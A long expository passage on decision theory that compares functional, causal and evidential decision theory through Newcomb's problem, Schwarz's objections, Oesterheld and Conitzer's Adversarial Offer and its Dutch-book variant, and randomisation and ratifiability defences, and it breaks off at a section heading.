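A program can lose the million in Newcomb's problem even if its author wanted it to take one box. Suppose the program takes both boxes if it can prove that doing so pays more, and the predictor runs an exact copy of it. If there is a proof that "if the program takes both boxes, it gets $1,000, and if it takes one box, it gets nothing", then the program and its copy both take two boxes, the opaque box is empty, and the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, this proof exists, so the program gets only $1,000.

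One remedy is to have the program first search for a proof that it will not take some option, and take that option at once if it finds one. Taking the option would make the proof's conclusion false, so a reliable proof system never produces such a proof. The program therefore can't prove in advance which option it will take, which blocks the argument above. But this remedy doesn't guarantee that the remaining proofs describe the options correctly.

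Another approach uses substitution instead of proofs. The program takes a description of the whole game, replaces every copy of its own code with a fixed answer, and runs the result once for each possible answer. This works if the predictor contains an exact copy of the code. If the predictor has translated the code into another language or found a shortcut, the program doesn't replace that version and treats the forecast as unaffected by its answer.

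### A program that can simulate its predictor

More computing power can also lower a program's earnings. Suppose a predictor is too slow to run the program but can prove simple facts about its code, while the program is fast enough to run the predictor and learn the forecast before choosing. If the program then takes whichever option pays more given that forecast, it will always take both boxes. The predictor can prove this in a few lines, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the program earns $1,000. A one-boxing program too slow to run the predictor would earn $1,000,000.

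The program has four possible policies once it has calculated the forecast:

| Policy | Correct forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Do what the forecast says | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | None | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The payoffs in the last two rows depend on what the predictor does when it can't prove what the agent will do. The safest policy is to ignore the forecast and take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that compares policies, which assign an act to each possible observation, rather than single acts.

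The difficulty is that the program deduces the forecast, like everything else about the game, instead of observing it. To consider a different output, it would have to suppose that a calculation it has already finished had a different result. It can avoid this by choosing a policy before it runs the predictor. The programmer then has to decide which calculations should come before that choice and which after, and there is no agreed rule for this.

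### Schwarz's criticism

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. His *On Functional Decision Theory* presents objections from that report and explains why he thinks the theory itself is wrong. In his main example, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 from someone with a ruinous secret. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that he can't prove this from premises that both sides accept.

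In the comments on Schwarz's post, a defender of FDT replied in 2022 that a fallible blackmailer changes the calculation and that FDT would pay a small enough demand. Schwarz answered that FDT still refuses to pay $1 if the blackmailer is reliable enough. Suppose exposure costs $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and a fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs $100,000 × e on average, so refusing is better only if e is below 1 in 100,000. Schwarz is right that such cases are possible, but a victim who refuses in one must have been threatened because of an extremely rare error.

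Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. Like the causalists who sort players by what their box held, he points out that CDT agents do better among agents who are already in the same situation. FDT agents do better only if we count how often each kind of agent gets into the favourable situation. He accepts that an engineer who wants to maximise an agent's lifetime earnings should count this, but not that it decides which acts are rational. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others and has enough pride to resist blackmail, though it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

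An engineer's answer also depends on the environment, since someone might reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside such cases as unfair. They consider a problem fair if the payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do, but not on how it reaches its decision. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Schwarz replies that a causalist won't accept the test, because to a causalist the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

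In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has evidence that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. FDT therefore seems to tell him to have children, although nothing he does now can affect whether he was born. One commenter objected that the father's choice was different, because the father's own existence wasn't at stake. Schwarz answered that the man only needs some reason to believe the choices were the same. The case is most troubling for FDT if the father had similar evidence about his own father, because the two men then faced the same problem.

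A reader of the post quoted dxu, a LessWrong participant, who argued that blackmail victims can't assume they are real, because they may be the hypothetical victim whose response the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer seems right if the blackmailer only reasons about the victim, since there is then no second victim who could be making the choice. But if the blackmailer runs a copy of the victim's code, the victim's certainty is misplaced, and dxu's argument becomes the same as Neal's.

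Schwarz's technical objection is that FDT relies on supposing that a procedure's output for a given input is different from what it actually is. That output is a mathematical fact, so the supposition is mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood, so "If FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty" would be true, but so would the same sentence with "full" in place of "empty". The same feature of logic leads the program above to take $5.

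Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a good account of such suppositions. They regard the problem as technical, since mathematicians already reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. A program that hasn't finished running is in a similar position, because it doesn't yet have its output. This comparison helps explain how the reasoning can make sense, but it doesn't give a programmer a method to implement.

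Schwarz suggests instead supposing something possible, that one is the kind of agent who takes a given option. This seems to be enough when the predictor reads the agent's code, because different code would have led to a different forecast. It is less clear that this would work for two independently written programs that compute the same function, because supposing that one had different code gives no obvious reason to suppose that the other did too.

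### When the predictor has only a rough model

For Yudkowsky and Soares, two working calculators can compute the same function even if their designs differ, so a predictor can compute the same function as a program without having its exact code. A model that is only roughly right is harder to classify. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that simulates Andy in a million rooms with walls of every colour except green, the colour of the real room. If 999 out of 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the predictor can be confident that the real Andy will too, provided wall colour doesn't affect his reasoning.

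Yudkowsky represents a predictor's rough model of Andy by drawing an arrow from the result of Andy's reasoning to the forecast and assigning a probability that the two match. He calls this "somewhat ad-hoc". He points the arrow this way because changing Andy's computation would change the predictor's simulation, but changing the simulation wouldn't change Andy.

One practical test of a predictor is to edit the program so that its output changes, let the predictor read the code again, and see whether the forecast changes too. Consider two predictors that are each right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. One follows the logic of the code and makes occasional mistakes, while the other looks only at the author's name. EDT's accuracy sum is 1.6 for both, so it recommends taking one box against either. FDT's sum is also 1.6 for the predictor that follows the logic, but it is only 1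 for the one that looks at the name, because editing the code doesn't change who wrote it, so FDT recommends taking both boxes against that predictor.

A program that follows FDT thus needs information about how the predictor works as well as how often it is right, as a commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out. Many real predictors would fall between these two, like Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's best language model, whose predictions depended mostly on the logic of the code but partly on the names in it. Even a slight dependence on the logic can be enough to make one-boxing the right choice under FDT. With the standard payoffs, one-boxing only has to raise the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points.

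The test also doesn't specify which part of the program to edit. Suppose a predictor bases its forecast only on the library that a program uses to make decisions. Changing the program's last line reverses its output without affecting the forecast, but switching to a different library may change both. FDT's recommendation depends on which edit counts as the procedure having a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the question of how an agent should identify what depends on its procedure, so their theory doesn't yet settle such cases.

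## Offers that take money from a predictable agent

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT program earns less than a one-boxing program but never loses money. It leaves with at least $1,000, and since it can foresee that the opaque box will be empty, it wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed a case in which a CDT agent gives money away although it could have kept what it had. They think this counts more heavily against a theory than low earnings do, because any theory earns less than a rival in a game that pays agents for using that rival. Such a case also gives other people a reason to seek out CDT agents, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem gains nothing by staging it.

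### Two boxes at a dollar each

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted it would not buy. So if she predicted that it would buy box 1, only box 2 holds money, and if she predicted that it would buy neither, both do. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about its average gain in dollars and has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

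Neal leaves open whether such an offer could really occur. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can easily arrange one. She runs a copy of the program and tosses two coins. If both land tails, she predicts one of the two options the copy didn't choose, picked at random. Otherwise, she predicts the option the copy chose. This makes her right exactly 75% of the time.

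The box the buyer takes is empty if the prediction was right and holds $3 if it was wrong. With a 25% chance of a wrong prediction and a price of $1, the buyer of either box loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so EDT and FDT recommend declining.

Under CDT, the buyer uses its credences about the prediction without taking its own purchase as evidence:

1. Let p₁ and p₂ be its credences that the seller predicted the purchase of box 1 and of box 2, and p₀ its credence that she predicted neither. These add up to 1.
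2. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted that the buyer would take it, so the credence that box 1 is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2, it is p₀ + p₁.
3. The two credences add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. One of them must therefore be at least 1/2.
4. CDT values that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = +$0.50 or more, which is better than declining.

A CDT buyer thus always buys a box. For example, if it is 60% confident that the seller predicted box 1 and 40% confident that she predicted box 2, it expects a net gain of 0.6 × $3 − $1 = $0.80 from box 2 and buys it. Once it has taken its purchase into account, it becomes 75% sure that box 2 is empty and values the box at $0.75, as the seller does, which is less than the $1 it paid. It could have foreseen this regret, but changing to box 1 would have led to the same regret about box 1.

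### How accurate the seller has to be

The seller can profit with much less than 75% accuracy. A CDT buyer always takes one of the boxes, so the seller would be right half the time if she guessed by tossing a coin. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, for some small ε > 0, and uses a prize of x dollars instead of $3. The buyer expects to gain at least x/2 − 1 dollars from one of the boxes, so he buys if x is above 2. The seller receives $1 and pays out (1/2 − ε)x on average, so she profits if x is below 2/(1 − 2ε). Some prize always meets both conditions. At 51% accuracy, for instance, she can use any prize between $2 and about $2.04.

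Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people are at least this predictable. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

Their paper assumes equal accuracies and equal prizes. Their argument can be extended to unequal ones, although they don't do so themselves. Write r₁ and r₂ for the seller's conditional accuracies when the buyer takes box 1 and box 2, and x₁ and x₂ for the prizes:

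1. Let q₁ and q₂ be the buyer's credences that box 1 and box 2 are full. At least one box is full, so q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1.
2. CDT permits declining only if neither box seems worth more than its price, which means q₁x₁ ≤ 1 and q₂x₂ ≤ 1. Then q₁ ≤ 1/x₁ and q₂ ≤ 1/x₂, so 1/x₁ + 1/x₂ must be at least 1.
3. If the seller makes 1/x₁ + 1/x₂ less than 1, a CDT buyer therefore buys a box whatever its credences are.
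4. When the buyer takes box i, the box is full with probability 1 − rᵢ. The seller profits on average if (1 − rᵢ)xᵢ < 1, or equivalently 1/xᵢ > 1 − rᵢ.
5. She needs 1/x₁ and 1/x₂ to exceed 1 − r₁ and 1 − r₂ while adding up to less than 1. She can find such prizes exactly when (1 − r₁) + (1 − r₂) < 1, that is, when r₁ + r₂ > 1.

The condition is that the accuracy sum, taken over the two purchases, exceeds 1. A seller who guesses blindly can't meet it. One who has any skill at telling the two kinds of purchase apart can, even if she is usually wrong about one of the boxes:

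| Accuracy (box 1, box 2) | Prize (box 1, box 2) | Buyer's real expectation (box 1, box 2) | CDT's value for the better-looking box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.75 | $3.00, $3.00 | −$0.25, −$0.25 | at least +$0.50 |
| 0.51, 0.51 | $2.02, $2.02 | −$0.01, −$0.01 | at least +$0.01 |
| 0.70, 0.50 | $2.50, $1.80 | −$0.25, −$0.10 | at least +$0.05 |
| 0.10, 0.95 | $1.09, $15.00 | −$0.02, −$0.25 | at least +$0.02 |

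Suppose, for example, that each box costs $1, the possible prizes are $2.50 in box 1 and $1.80 in box 2, and the predictor's accuracies are 0.7 for box 1 and 0.5 for box 2. Since 1/2.50 + 1/1.80 is about 0.96, which is less than 1, the buyer must buy. The real expectations are 0.3 × $2.50 − $1 = −$0.25 for box 1 and 0.5 × $1.80 − $1 = −$0.10 for box 2.

Whichever box the buyer takes, the seller can secure any average profit below S − 1 dollars per sale, but no more, where S = r₁ + r₂. At 75% accuracy the limit is $0.50, which she approaches by lowering the prizes from $3 towards $2. A bettor who follows the predictor at base-rate odds also gains S − 1 dollars on average for each dollar staked. If the buyer may take one of n boxes, at least n − 1 are full, and the seller can still profit whenever her n accuracies add up to more than 1.

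### Paying to avoid the offer

An unlucky seller can still lose money on a particular sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss, without assuming a perfect predictor. Since the buyer regrets its purchase, the seller could offer to reverse the sale for a small fee. But a buyer who knew about this in advance might foresee paying the fee and never buy a box. They put the extra choice before the sale instead:

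1. On Sunday, the seller makes her prediction and fills the boxes.
2. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict the buyer's answer to this.
3. On Tuesday, if the buyer didn't pay, it faces the Adversarial Offer.

An agent that refuses on both days loses nothing, but a CDT buyer pays the $0.20. On Monday it can't bind itself to decline on Tuesday, so it forecasts Tuesday's choice as it would any other event. It expects to buy a box, and whichever box it buys, it expects that box to be full with probability 0.25. Facing the offer would therefore lose it $0.25 on average, so it pays $0.20 to avoid the offer. It would pay any fee below $0.25. The seller would earn more on average if the buyer refused to pay the fee, but the $0.20 is certain.

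CDT's calculation on Monday is sensible given what will happen on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an EDT agent would also pay if it knew it would be using CDT the next day. If there is a fault, it is in Tuesday's purchase. Oesterheld and Conitzer also answer the objection that a fair bookmaker shouldn't know more than the client. An outside predictor can fill the boxes and hand them over closed, so the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer.

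A causalist may reply that a rational agent's preferences can change over time, as a CDT agent's do in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has examined the agent. An EDT agent's preferences change similarly when both boxes are transparent, because it would commit to one-boxing before seeing the contents but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in these examples the CDT agent loses its influence over the box between the two times, and the EDT agent's act stops being evidence about the box. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since Tuesday's choice only changes from a future act into a present one.

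*Frustration and Delay* isolates this difference in a case where the agent needn't expect to follow CDT later. Five minutes ago, a brain scan indicated which of two boxes the player would eventually take, and the experimenters left that box empty and put $1,000,000 in the other. The player can take either box now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't affect the scan, the boxes' contents or the later choice of box, and isn't evidence about them.

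CDT nevertheless recommends turning the offer down. It values at least one box at $500,000 or more if taken now. If the player waits five minutes, the value of a box depends on a forecast of their own behaviour. With a 99% accurate scan, they can expect only $10,000 from the box, or $11,000 including the free $1,000. CDT recommends turning down the free money whenever the scan is more than 50.1% accurate.

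### Schwarz's reply

*More troublesome sequential choices* (Schwarz, 2021) denies that CDT recommends buying a box at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the options using the buyer's credences before it deliberates. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which the chosen option must still look best at the moment of choice. Buying either box fails this test, since an agent about to buy box 1 thinks the money is probably in box 2. Declining also fails, because an agent sure it will decline thinks each box is probably full.

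Schwarz concludes that the agent should remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end, the predictor can only guess between the boxes. The agent then finds $3 half the time and makes an average profit of $0.50. It has no reason to pay on Monday, and it earns more than an EDT agent.

This doesn't help a deterministic program whose code the seller can run. Suppose the program starts out more likely to choose box 1, calculates that box 2 is then the better choice, shifts towards box 2, and ends up giving each box a 50% chance. It still has to output a choice, so its code needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the lower-numbered box. The seller's copy runs the same calculation and applies the same rule, so she knows in advance that the program will buy box 1, even if it has no preference between the boxes.

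Schwarz recognises that the predictor may be able to foresee how the indecision ends, in which case there is no stable answer. While the program above is undecided, each box looks worth $0.50 to it, if the seller's mistakes always consist in naming the other box. But letting the tie-break rule decide is worth −$0.25. He thinks declining is still intuitively better than buying, and if so, the agent has no reason to pay on Monday. Alternatively, rationality may neither permit nor forbid any of the options. An agent that expects to buy a box could then reasonably pay the $0.20, and Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be. He would be more worried if CDT approved every choice that led to the sure loss, but he thinks it doesn't do so here.

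The reply shows that a causalist doesn't have to endorse buying a box. But it doesn't specify what a program should do when every option looks worse than another. CDT's comparison of the options can't show that declining is better than buying, because an agent that is sure it will decline values each box at $1.25 or more. A program that declines in such cases therefore needs an additional rule.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow published another case in 2021 that Schwarz finds harder. A player takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). The predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the player to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the player has taken A. If the player is going to keep it, A probably holds nothing and B holds $100. If the player is going to swap, A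 probably holds the debt and B holds nothing. B is worth $100 more than A either way, so CDT recommends paying $60 for it. Against a perfect predictor, players who swap always lose $60, while those who keep their box break even.

Here, the decision to swap is stable, so Schwarz can't deny that CDT recommends it. He argues instead that the game is unfavourable to CDT agents in the same way as Newcomb's problem. The predictor gives a debt to a player she expects to swap, and an empty box to one she expects not to. This position is consistent for someone who already accepts two-boxing, since swapping would leave either player better off, but a program that follows CDT still loses $60 in every game.

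### Earlier cases with the same structure

In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory, a man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death will be waiting in the city that a reliable predictor expected him to choose. As soon as the man settles on one city, the other looks safer. But he has to choose, and neither choice loses him money, so the case gives nobody a way to take money from him.

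Spencer and Wells include a safe option in the Frustrater, a case from *Why Take Both Boxes?*. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. If the predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, she put $100 in the other. If she expected the agent to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. CDT never recommends the envelope, although it seems the obvious choice, since agents who take a box usually find it empty. Whatever the agent's credences, CDT's values for the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, which exceeds the envelope's $40.

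Someone who dislikes risk might also prefer the envelope. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that causalists can therefore treat the Frustrater however they already treat risk aversion. Risk aversion doesn't explain why declining seems right in the Adversarial Offer, because Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the buyer is risk-neutral.

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer adds an earlier choice between a room where the agent receives $35 and a room where it faces the Frustrater. An agent that knows it will follow CDT expects to pick an empty box in the second room, so it takes the $35, although it could have had $40 by taking the envelope in the second room. Spencer thinks a perfectly rational agent would never need to protect itself from its own later choices in this way.

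An agent can make the same mistake repeatedly. In a scenario that Stuart Armstrong posted on a forum, a player chooses "zero", "one" or "leave". If a predictor correctly predicted the player's number, the player loses 1 unit and plays again. If the prediction was wrong, the player gains 3 units and the game ends. By the player's unconditional credences, at least one of the numbers has a 50% or greater chance of differing from the prediction, so CDT values playing at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 or more. Against a perfect predictor, a CDT player keeps losing and never leaves. Casper describes a similar game in which the predictor has the agent's source code. The player can see that the predictor has always been right and can expect it to be right about everyone else, but CDT doesn't use this record to compare "zero" and "one".

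An ordinary person can predict an agent well enough to profit from a bet on rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an acquaintance offers you $6 if you win and asks for $5 if you lose, and no money changes hands after a draw. From experience, you know that you win 30% of your games against them and lose 40%, so playing is worth 0.3 × $6 − 0.4 × $5 = −$0.20. But whatever the opponent is about to play, one of your three moves wins $6, one loses $5 and one draws. CDT's values for the three moves therefore always add up to $1, so at least one move is worth 33 cents or more, and CDT recommends playing.

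### Whether the loss counts against CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer respond to the possible objection that CDT was never meant for such situations and shouldn't be judged by them. They argue that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantage over EDT. Anyone who excluded the offer would also still need a theory for agents that other people can predict, such as computer programs. This answer is convincing for a program that trades with strangers who may have its code. Such offers are rare today, but a seller earns money by making them, so the program can't rely on their staying rare.

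Spencer and Wells also describe a commuter who can take a ferry or one of two highways. Commuters think alike, so whichever highway this one picks is probably the crowded one. In their version, the clear highway is only slightly faster than the ferry and the crowded one is much slower, so CDT would also favour the ferry if the two highways seemed equally likely to be clear. If the ferry instead takes 60 minutes, the clear highway 20 and the crowded one 80, CDT always favours a highway, because the expected times for the two highways add up to 100 minutes and at least one must be 50 or less. Yet most commuters who follow CDT then spend 80 minutes on the road.

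Another objection is that the argument begs the question. The figure of −$0.25 comes from the probability that a box is full given that the buyer takes it, and causalists deny that this probability should guide the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two theories differ on what "expected" should mean, which is one reason they wanted a version in which the loss is certain.

But the seller's earnings aren't in dispute. Suppose 1,000 CDT programs accept the original offer, half of them buy each box, and whenever the seller is wrong, she has predicted the other box. She takes in $1,000 and pays out $3 to each of 250 programs, so she keeps $250. A seller who follows CDT would make the same forecast and be just as eager to sell. The +$0.50 is what the programs would average if, after the seller had filled the boxes, an operator ignored their outputs and tossed a coin to decide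 which box each program bought.

Sorting players by what their boxes held favours two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't favour buyers here:

| | Only box 1 is full | Only box 2 is full | Both are full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

For each box, there is at least one column where buying it is no better than declining, so the dominance argument, the main support for two-boxing, doesn't support buying either box. The recommendation to buy depends entirely on weighting the columns by credences that ignore the buyer's own choice, and the buyer abandons those credences as soon as it has paid.

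Spencer and Wells, who favor taking both boxes, accept that one-boxers are richer only because their opaque boxes are usually full. But they point out that in some of their cases everyone has the same amount of money available. In one, a player presses a white or a black button to open the corresponding box, and a predictor has put $100 in the box she expects to stay closed. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but her predictions are 90% accurate for right-handed presses and only 50% accurate for left-handed ones. Left-handed players average $50 and right-handed players $15, although each had $105 available. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller puts more money in the boxes of agents she expects to decline, but this can't explain why agents who decline do better, since they take none of it.

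The button case also challenges dominance, because pressing a given button with the right hand always pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. Spencer and Wells conclude that an agent may sometimes choose a dominated option. They still defend two-boxing, but without relying on dominance. An agent in Newcomb's problem can know both that it will take both boxes and that doing so maximises value under CDT. In the Frustrater, an agent that knows which option it will take also knows that another option has a higher value under CDT, so Spencer and Wells think that CDT can't guide its choice. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* combines the two problems to show how hard it is to defend two-boxing and taking the envelope together.

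The opt-out version avoids the dispute about expectations because the CDT buyer is certain to lose $0.20. It assumes instead that a rational agent never makes a sequence of choices that leads to an avoidable sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, so it would be odd to accept them for that purpose but reject them when they are used against CDT. Spencer also rejects CDT, but he thinks a rational agent can make such a sequence of choices. In his example, which involves a bet on the predictor's accuracy, the agent's earlier and later selves are like the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each chooses rationally but together they lose.

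Weatherson (2024) argues more generally in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two theories, there are cases in which one earns more on average than the other. He also presents a case with several choices over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. These cases weaken any argument that infers irrationality directly from lower earnings, including the argument from the opt-out fee. They have less force against the original Adversarial Offer, in which the agent makes a single choice, can decline at no cost, and knows before it buys that it will regret the purchase.

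## Randomising and other defences

A causalist who doesn't want to lose money to the Adversarial Offer can give the buyer a coin that the seller can't predict, or change the buyer's decision rule.

### An unpredictable coin

Suppose the buyer tosses a fair coin to decide which box to buy. It has to be a physical coin, since a seller with the code and the seed could compute a pseudo-random result in advance. If she predicted a purchase, she put $3 in one of the boxes, and the buyer picks that box half the time. The buyer gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, and the seller loses the same amount. Her accuracies for the two boxes add up to 1, because her prediction is independent of the coin.

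The coin needn't be fair. If a program buys box 1 with probability q above 1/2, a seller who reads q in the code will predict box 1 and fill box 2. The program then finds money with probability 1 − q, so with a $3 prize it profits on average if q is below 2/3. With a $2.04 prize, q has to be below about 0.51, and even with a fair coin the program gains only two cents on average.

EDT strictly prefers tossing the coin to declining, but CDT only permits it. If CDT values the boxes at V₁ and V₂, buying box 1 with probability q and box 2 otherwise is worth

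qV₁ + (1 − q)V₂.

This average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so tossing the coin is as good as buying the better-looking box only when V₁ = V₂, and is otherwise worse. Even when the values are equal, a CDT buyer may break the tie alphabetically, and Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that such a buyer still loses money. They also note that the buyer may not be indifferent if one box always contains an extra cent.

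### A seller who empties the boxes

The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise, so a buyer who tosses the coin pays $1 for an empty box. She can't foresee how the coin will land, but the decision to toss it is as predictable as any other. If the buyer is a program, the instruction to consult a random source is in its code.

This response gives CDT a way to decline. In the original offer, the buyer knew that at least one box was full, but now it may suspect that both are empty. Let c be its credence that they are. Its credences that box 1 and box 2 are full add up to at least 1 − c, so one of them is at least (1 − c)/2. The expected payout from that box is then at least $3 × (1 − c)/2, which is more than the $1 price if c is below 1/3, so the box looks worth buying. If c is higher, CDT may recommend declining.

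Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one way for the seller to prevent this, which is to watch the buyer and remove the money if it tosses a coin. Tossing the coin then causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT rejects it, and the buyer faces the original choice again. If the buyer is a program, an operator could log any request it makes to a random source.

Alternatively, she can raise the prizes for a buyer who suspects that the boxes are empty. A prize of x dollars is certain to tempt the buyer if x(1 − c)/2 is above 1. If the buyer chooses without tossing a coin and the seller is 75% accurate, she profits on average as long as 0.25x is below 1. She can therefore offer almost $4, which is enough to tempt any buyer whose c is below 50%. A more accurate seller can offer larger prizes and so tempt buyers with a higher c.

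Nozick stipulated in 1969 that the predictor in Newcomb's problem leaves the opaque box empty if the player randomises. Neal calls this restriction unmotivated, since people often randomise in games. He compares it to leaving the box empty for any player who uses logarithms while deliberating.

The comparison holds for a predictor who punishes every coin toss, including tosses that don't affect the choice. But a program that buys each box half the time behaves differently from one that always buys box 1, whereas two programs that reach the same output by different mathematics behave alike. A seller who responds to the buyer's probabilities is responding to its behaviour, which Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness allows. She also has a commercial reason to do so, because she loses money on buyers she can't predict. Neal's complaint is more convincing against Newcomb's predictor, who has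 no such reason.

Neal mentions a milder rule from Scott Aaronson, under which the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p for a player who takes one box with probability p. The player then receives 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, so EDT recommends p = 1, while CDT still recommends p = 0. The two theories still disagree under this rule and no player is penalised for randomising, although the predictor is right only half the time about a player who tosses a fair coin. If the seller in the Adversarial Offer similarly drew her prediction using the buyer's probabilities, a buyer with a fair coin would keep its $0.50 profit.

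### Choices that approve of themselves

An option is ratifiable if it still looks best by CDT once the agent is sure of taking it. In Newcomb's problem, the dominance argument makes two-boxing ratifiable and one-boxing not. Schwarz's version of CDT requires every choice to pass this test, which none of the buyer's three options in the Adversarial Offer does:

| The buyer is sure it will | CDT's value for box 1 | CDT's value for box 2 | CDT's value for declining |
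|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | at least $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | at least $1.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |

The $1.25 is 0.75 × $3 − $1, because a box that the buyer is sure it won't buy is full with probability at least 75%.

If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, buying each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure of doing this expects to gain $0.50 from either box, so neither is better than the coin. But the seller might leave the boxes empty when she predicts a coin toss. If she is right about this 75% of the time, a buyer who is sure of tossing the coin expects to lose at least $0.25 on either box and would rather decline. The coin toss then fails too, so again no option is ratifiable.

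This result depends on the seller changing her behaviour suddenly, emptying both boxes if there is even a slight chance that the buyer will buy the other box. If she responded only to a limited number of samples from the buyer's random choice, the expected payoffs would change gradually with the buyer's probabilities, and a fixed-point theorem would guarantee at least one ratifiable option.

A ratificationist might want the buyer to hide that it is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well deny that Newcomb-type cases are possible or relevant. Hiding the randomisation is especially difficult for a program whose code the seller has read.

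The LessWrong wiki page *Death in Damascus* describes another way to profit from the same instability. The agent chooses a city and, at the same time, whether to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if it survives. If it estimates Death's location without taking its own choice into account, it gives itself at least a 50% chance of surviving in one of the cities, so it values the ticket at $5.50 or more and buys it. Once it has chosen, it expects to die and will sell the ticket back for a cent, losing $0.99. Reconsidering would not help, because the agent would want to change any choice it made.

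### Deliberating until the credences settle

Deliberational versions of CDT treat a choice as a process. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, describes a version based on work by the philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, who both built on Brian Skyrms's. It works as follows:

1. The agent gives each of its options a credence strictly between 0 and 1 that it will end up taking it.
2. It works out what these credences imply about the prediction and calculates CDT's value for each option.
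3. It raises its credence in the better options a little and lowers its credence in the worse ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the credences stop changing.

Suppose the buyer in the Adversarial Offer starts out 60% confident that it will buy box 1 and 40% confident that it will buy box 2, with almost no probability on declining. If the seller always names the other box when she is wrong, the probability that she predicted box 1 is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. Box 2 is then worth 0.55 × $3 − $1 = $0.65 and box 1 is worth $0.35, so the buyer shifts towards box 2. It settles when it is 50% confident of buying each box and values both at $0.50.

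The process also produces a tie when the boxes differ. If box 1 always contains an extra cent, the buyer settles on choosing box 1 with a probability of about 50.3%, where the slightly higher chance that box 1 is empty exactly cancels the extra cent.

Some philosophers, including Levi, deny that agents can coherently assign probabilities to options they are still considering. Lu finds Alan Hájek's defence of such probabilities more convincing. A program can at least implement them as numbers that it updates while it runs.

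Causalists disagree about what the agent should do once it has settled. William Harper thinks it must choose at random with the probabilities it has reached, so that, in a phrase Lu quotes, it has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". He argues in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* that game theory already relies on such random choices, so causalists can use them without adopting anything mysterious. Joyce allows the agent to pick any option that still has a positive probability, breaking ties arbitrarily. Plommer argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) that a version defended by Arntzenius and David Wallace calculates expected utility incorrectly in many cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

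None of this helps a buyer who can't randomise. Harper's view requires the buyer to be able to randomise. Joyce's view lets the buyer use a fixed tie-break, but a seller who has the buyer's code can predict it. Solomon, who defends CDT in the Frustrater case, calls the right response to pure instability an open problem.

### Whether to pay for a coin

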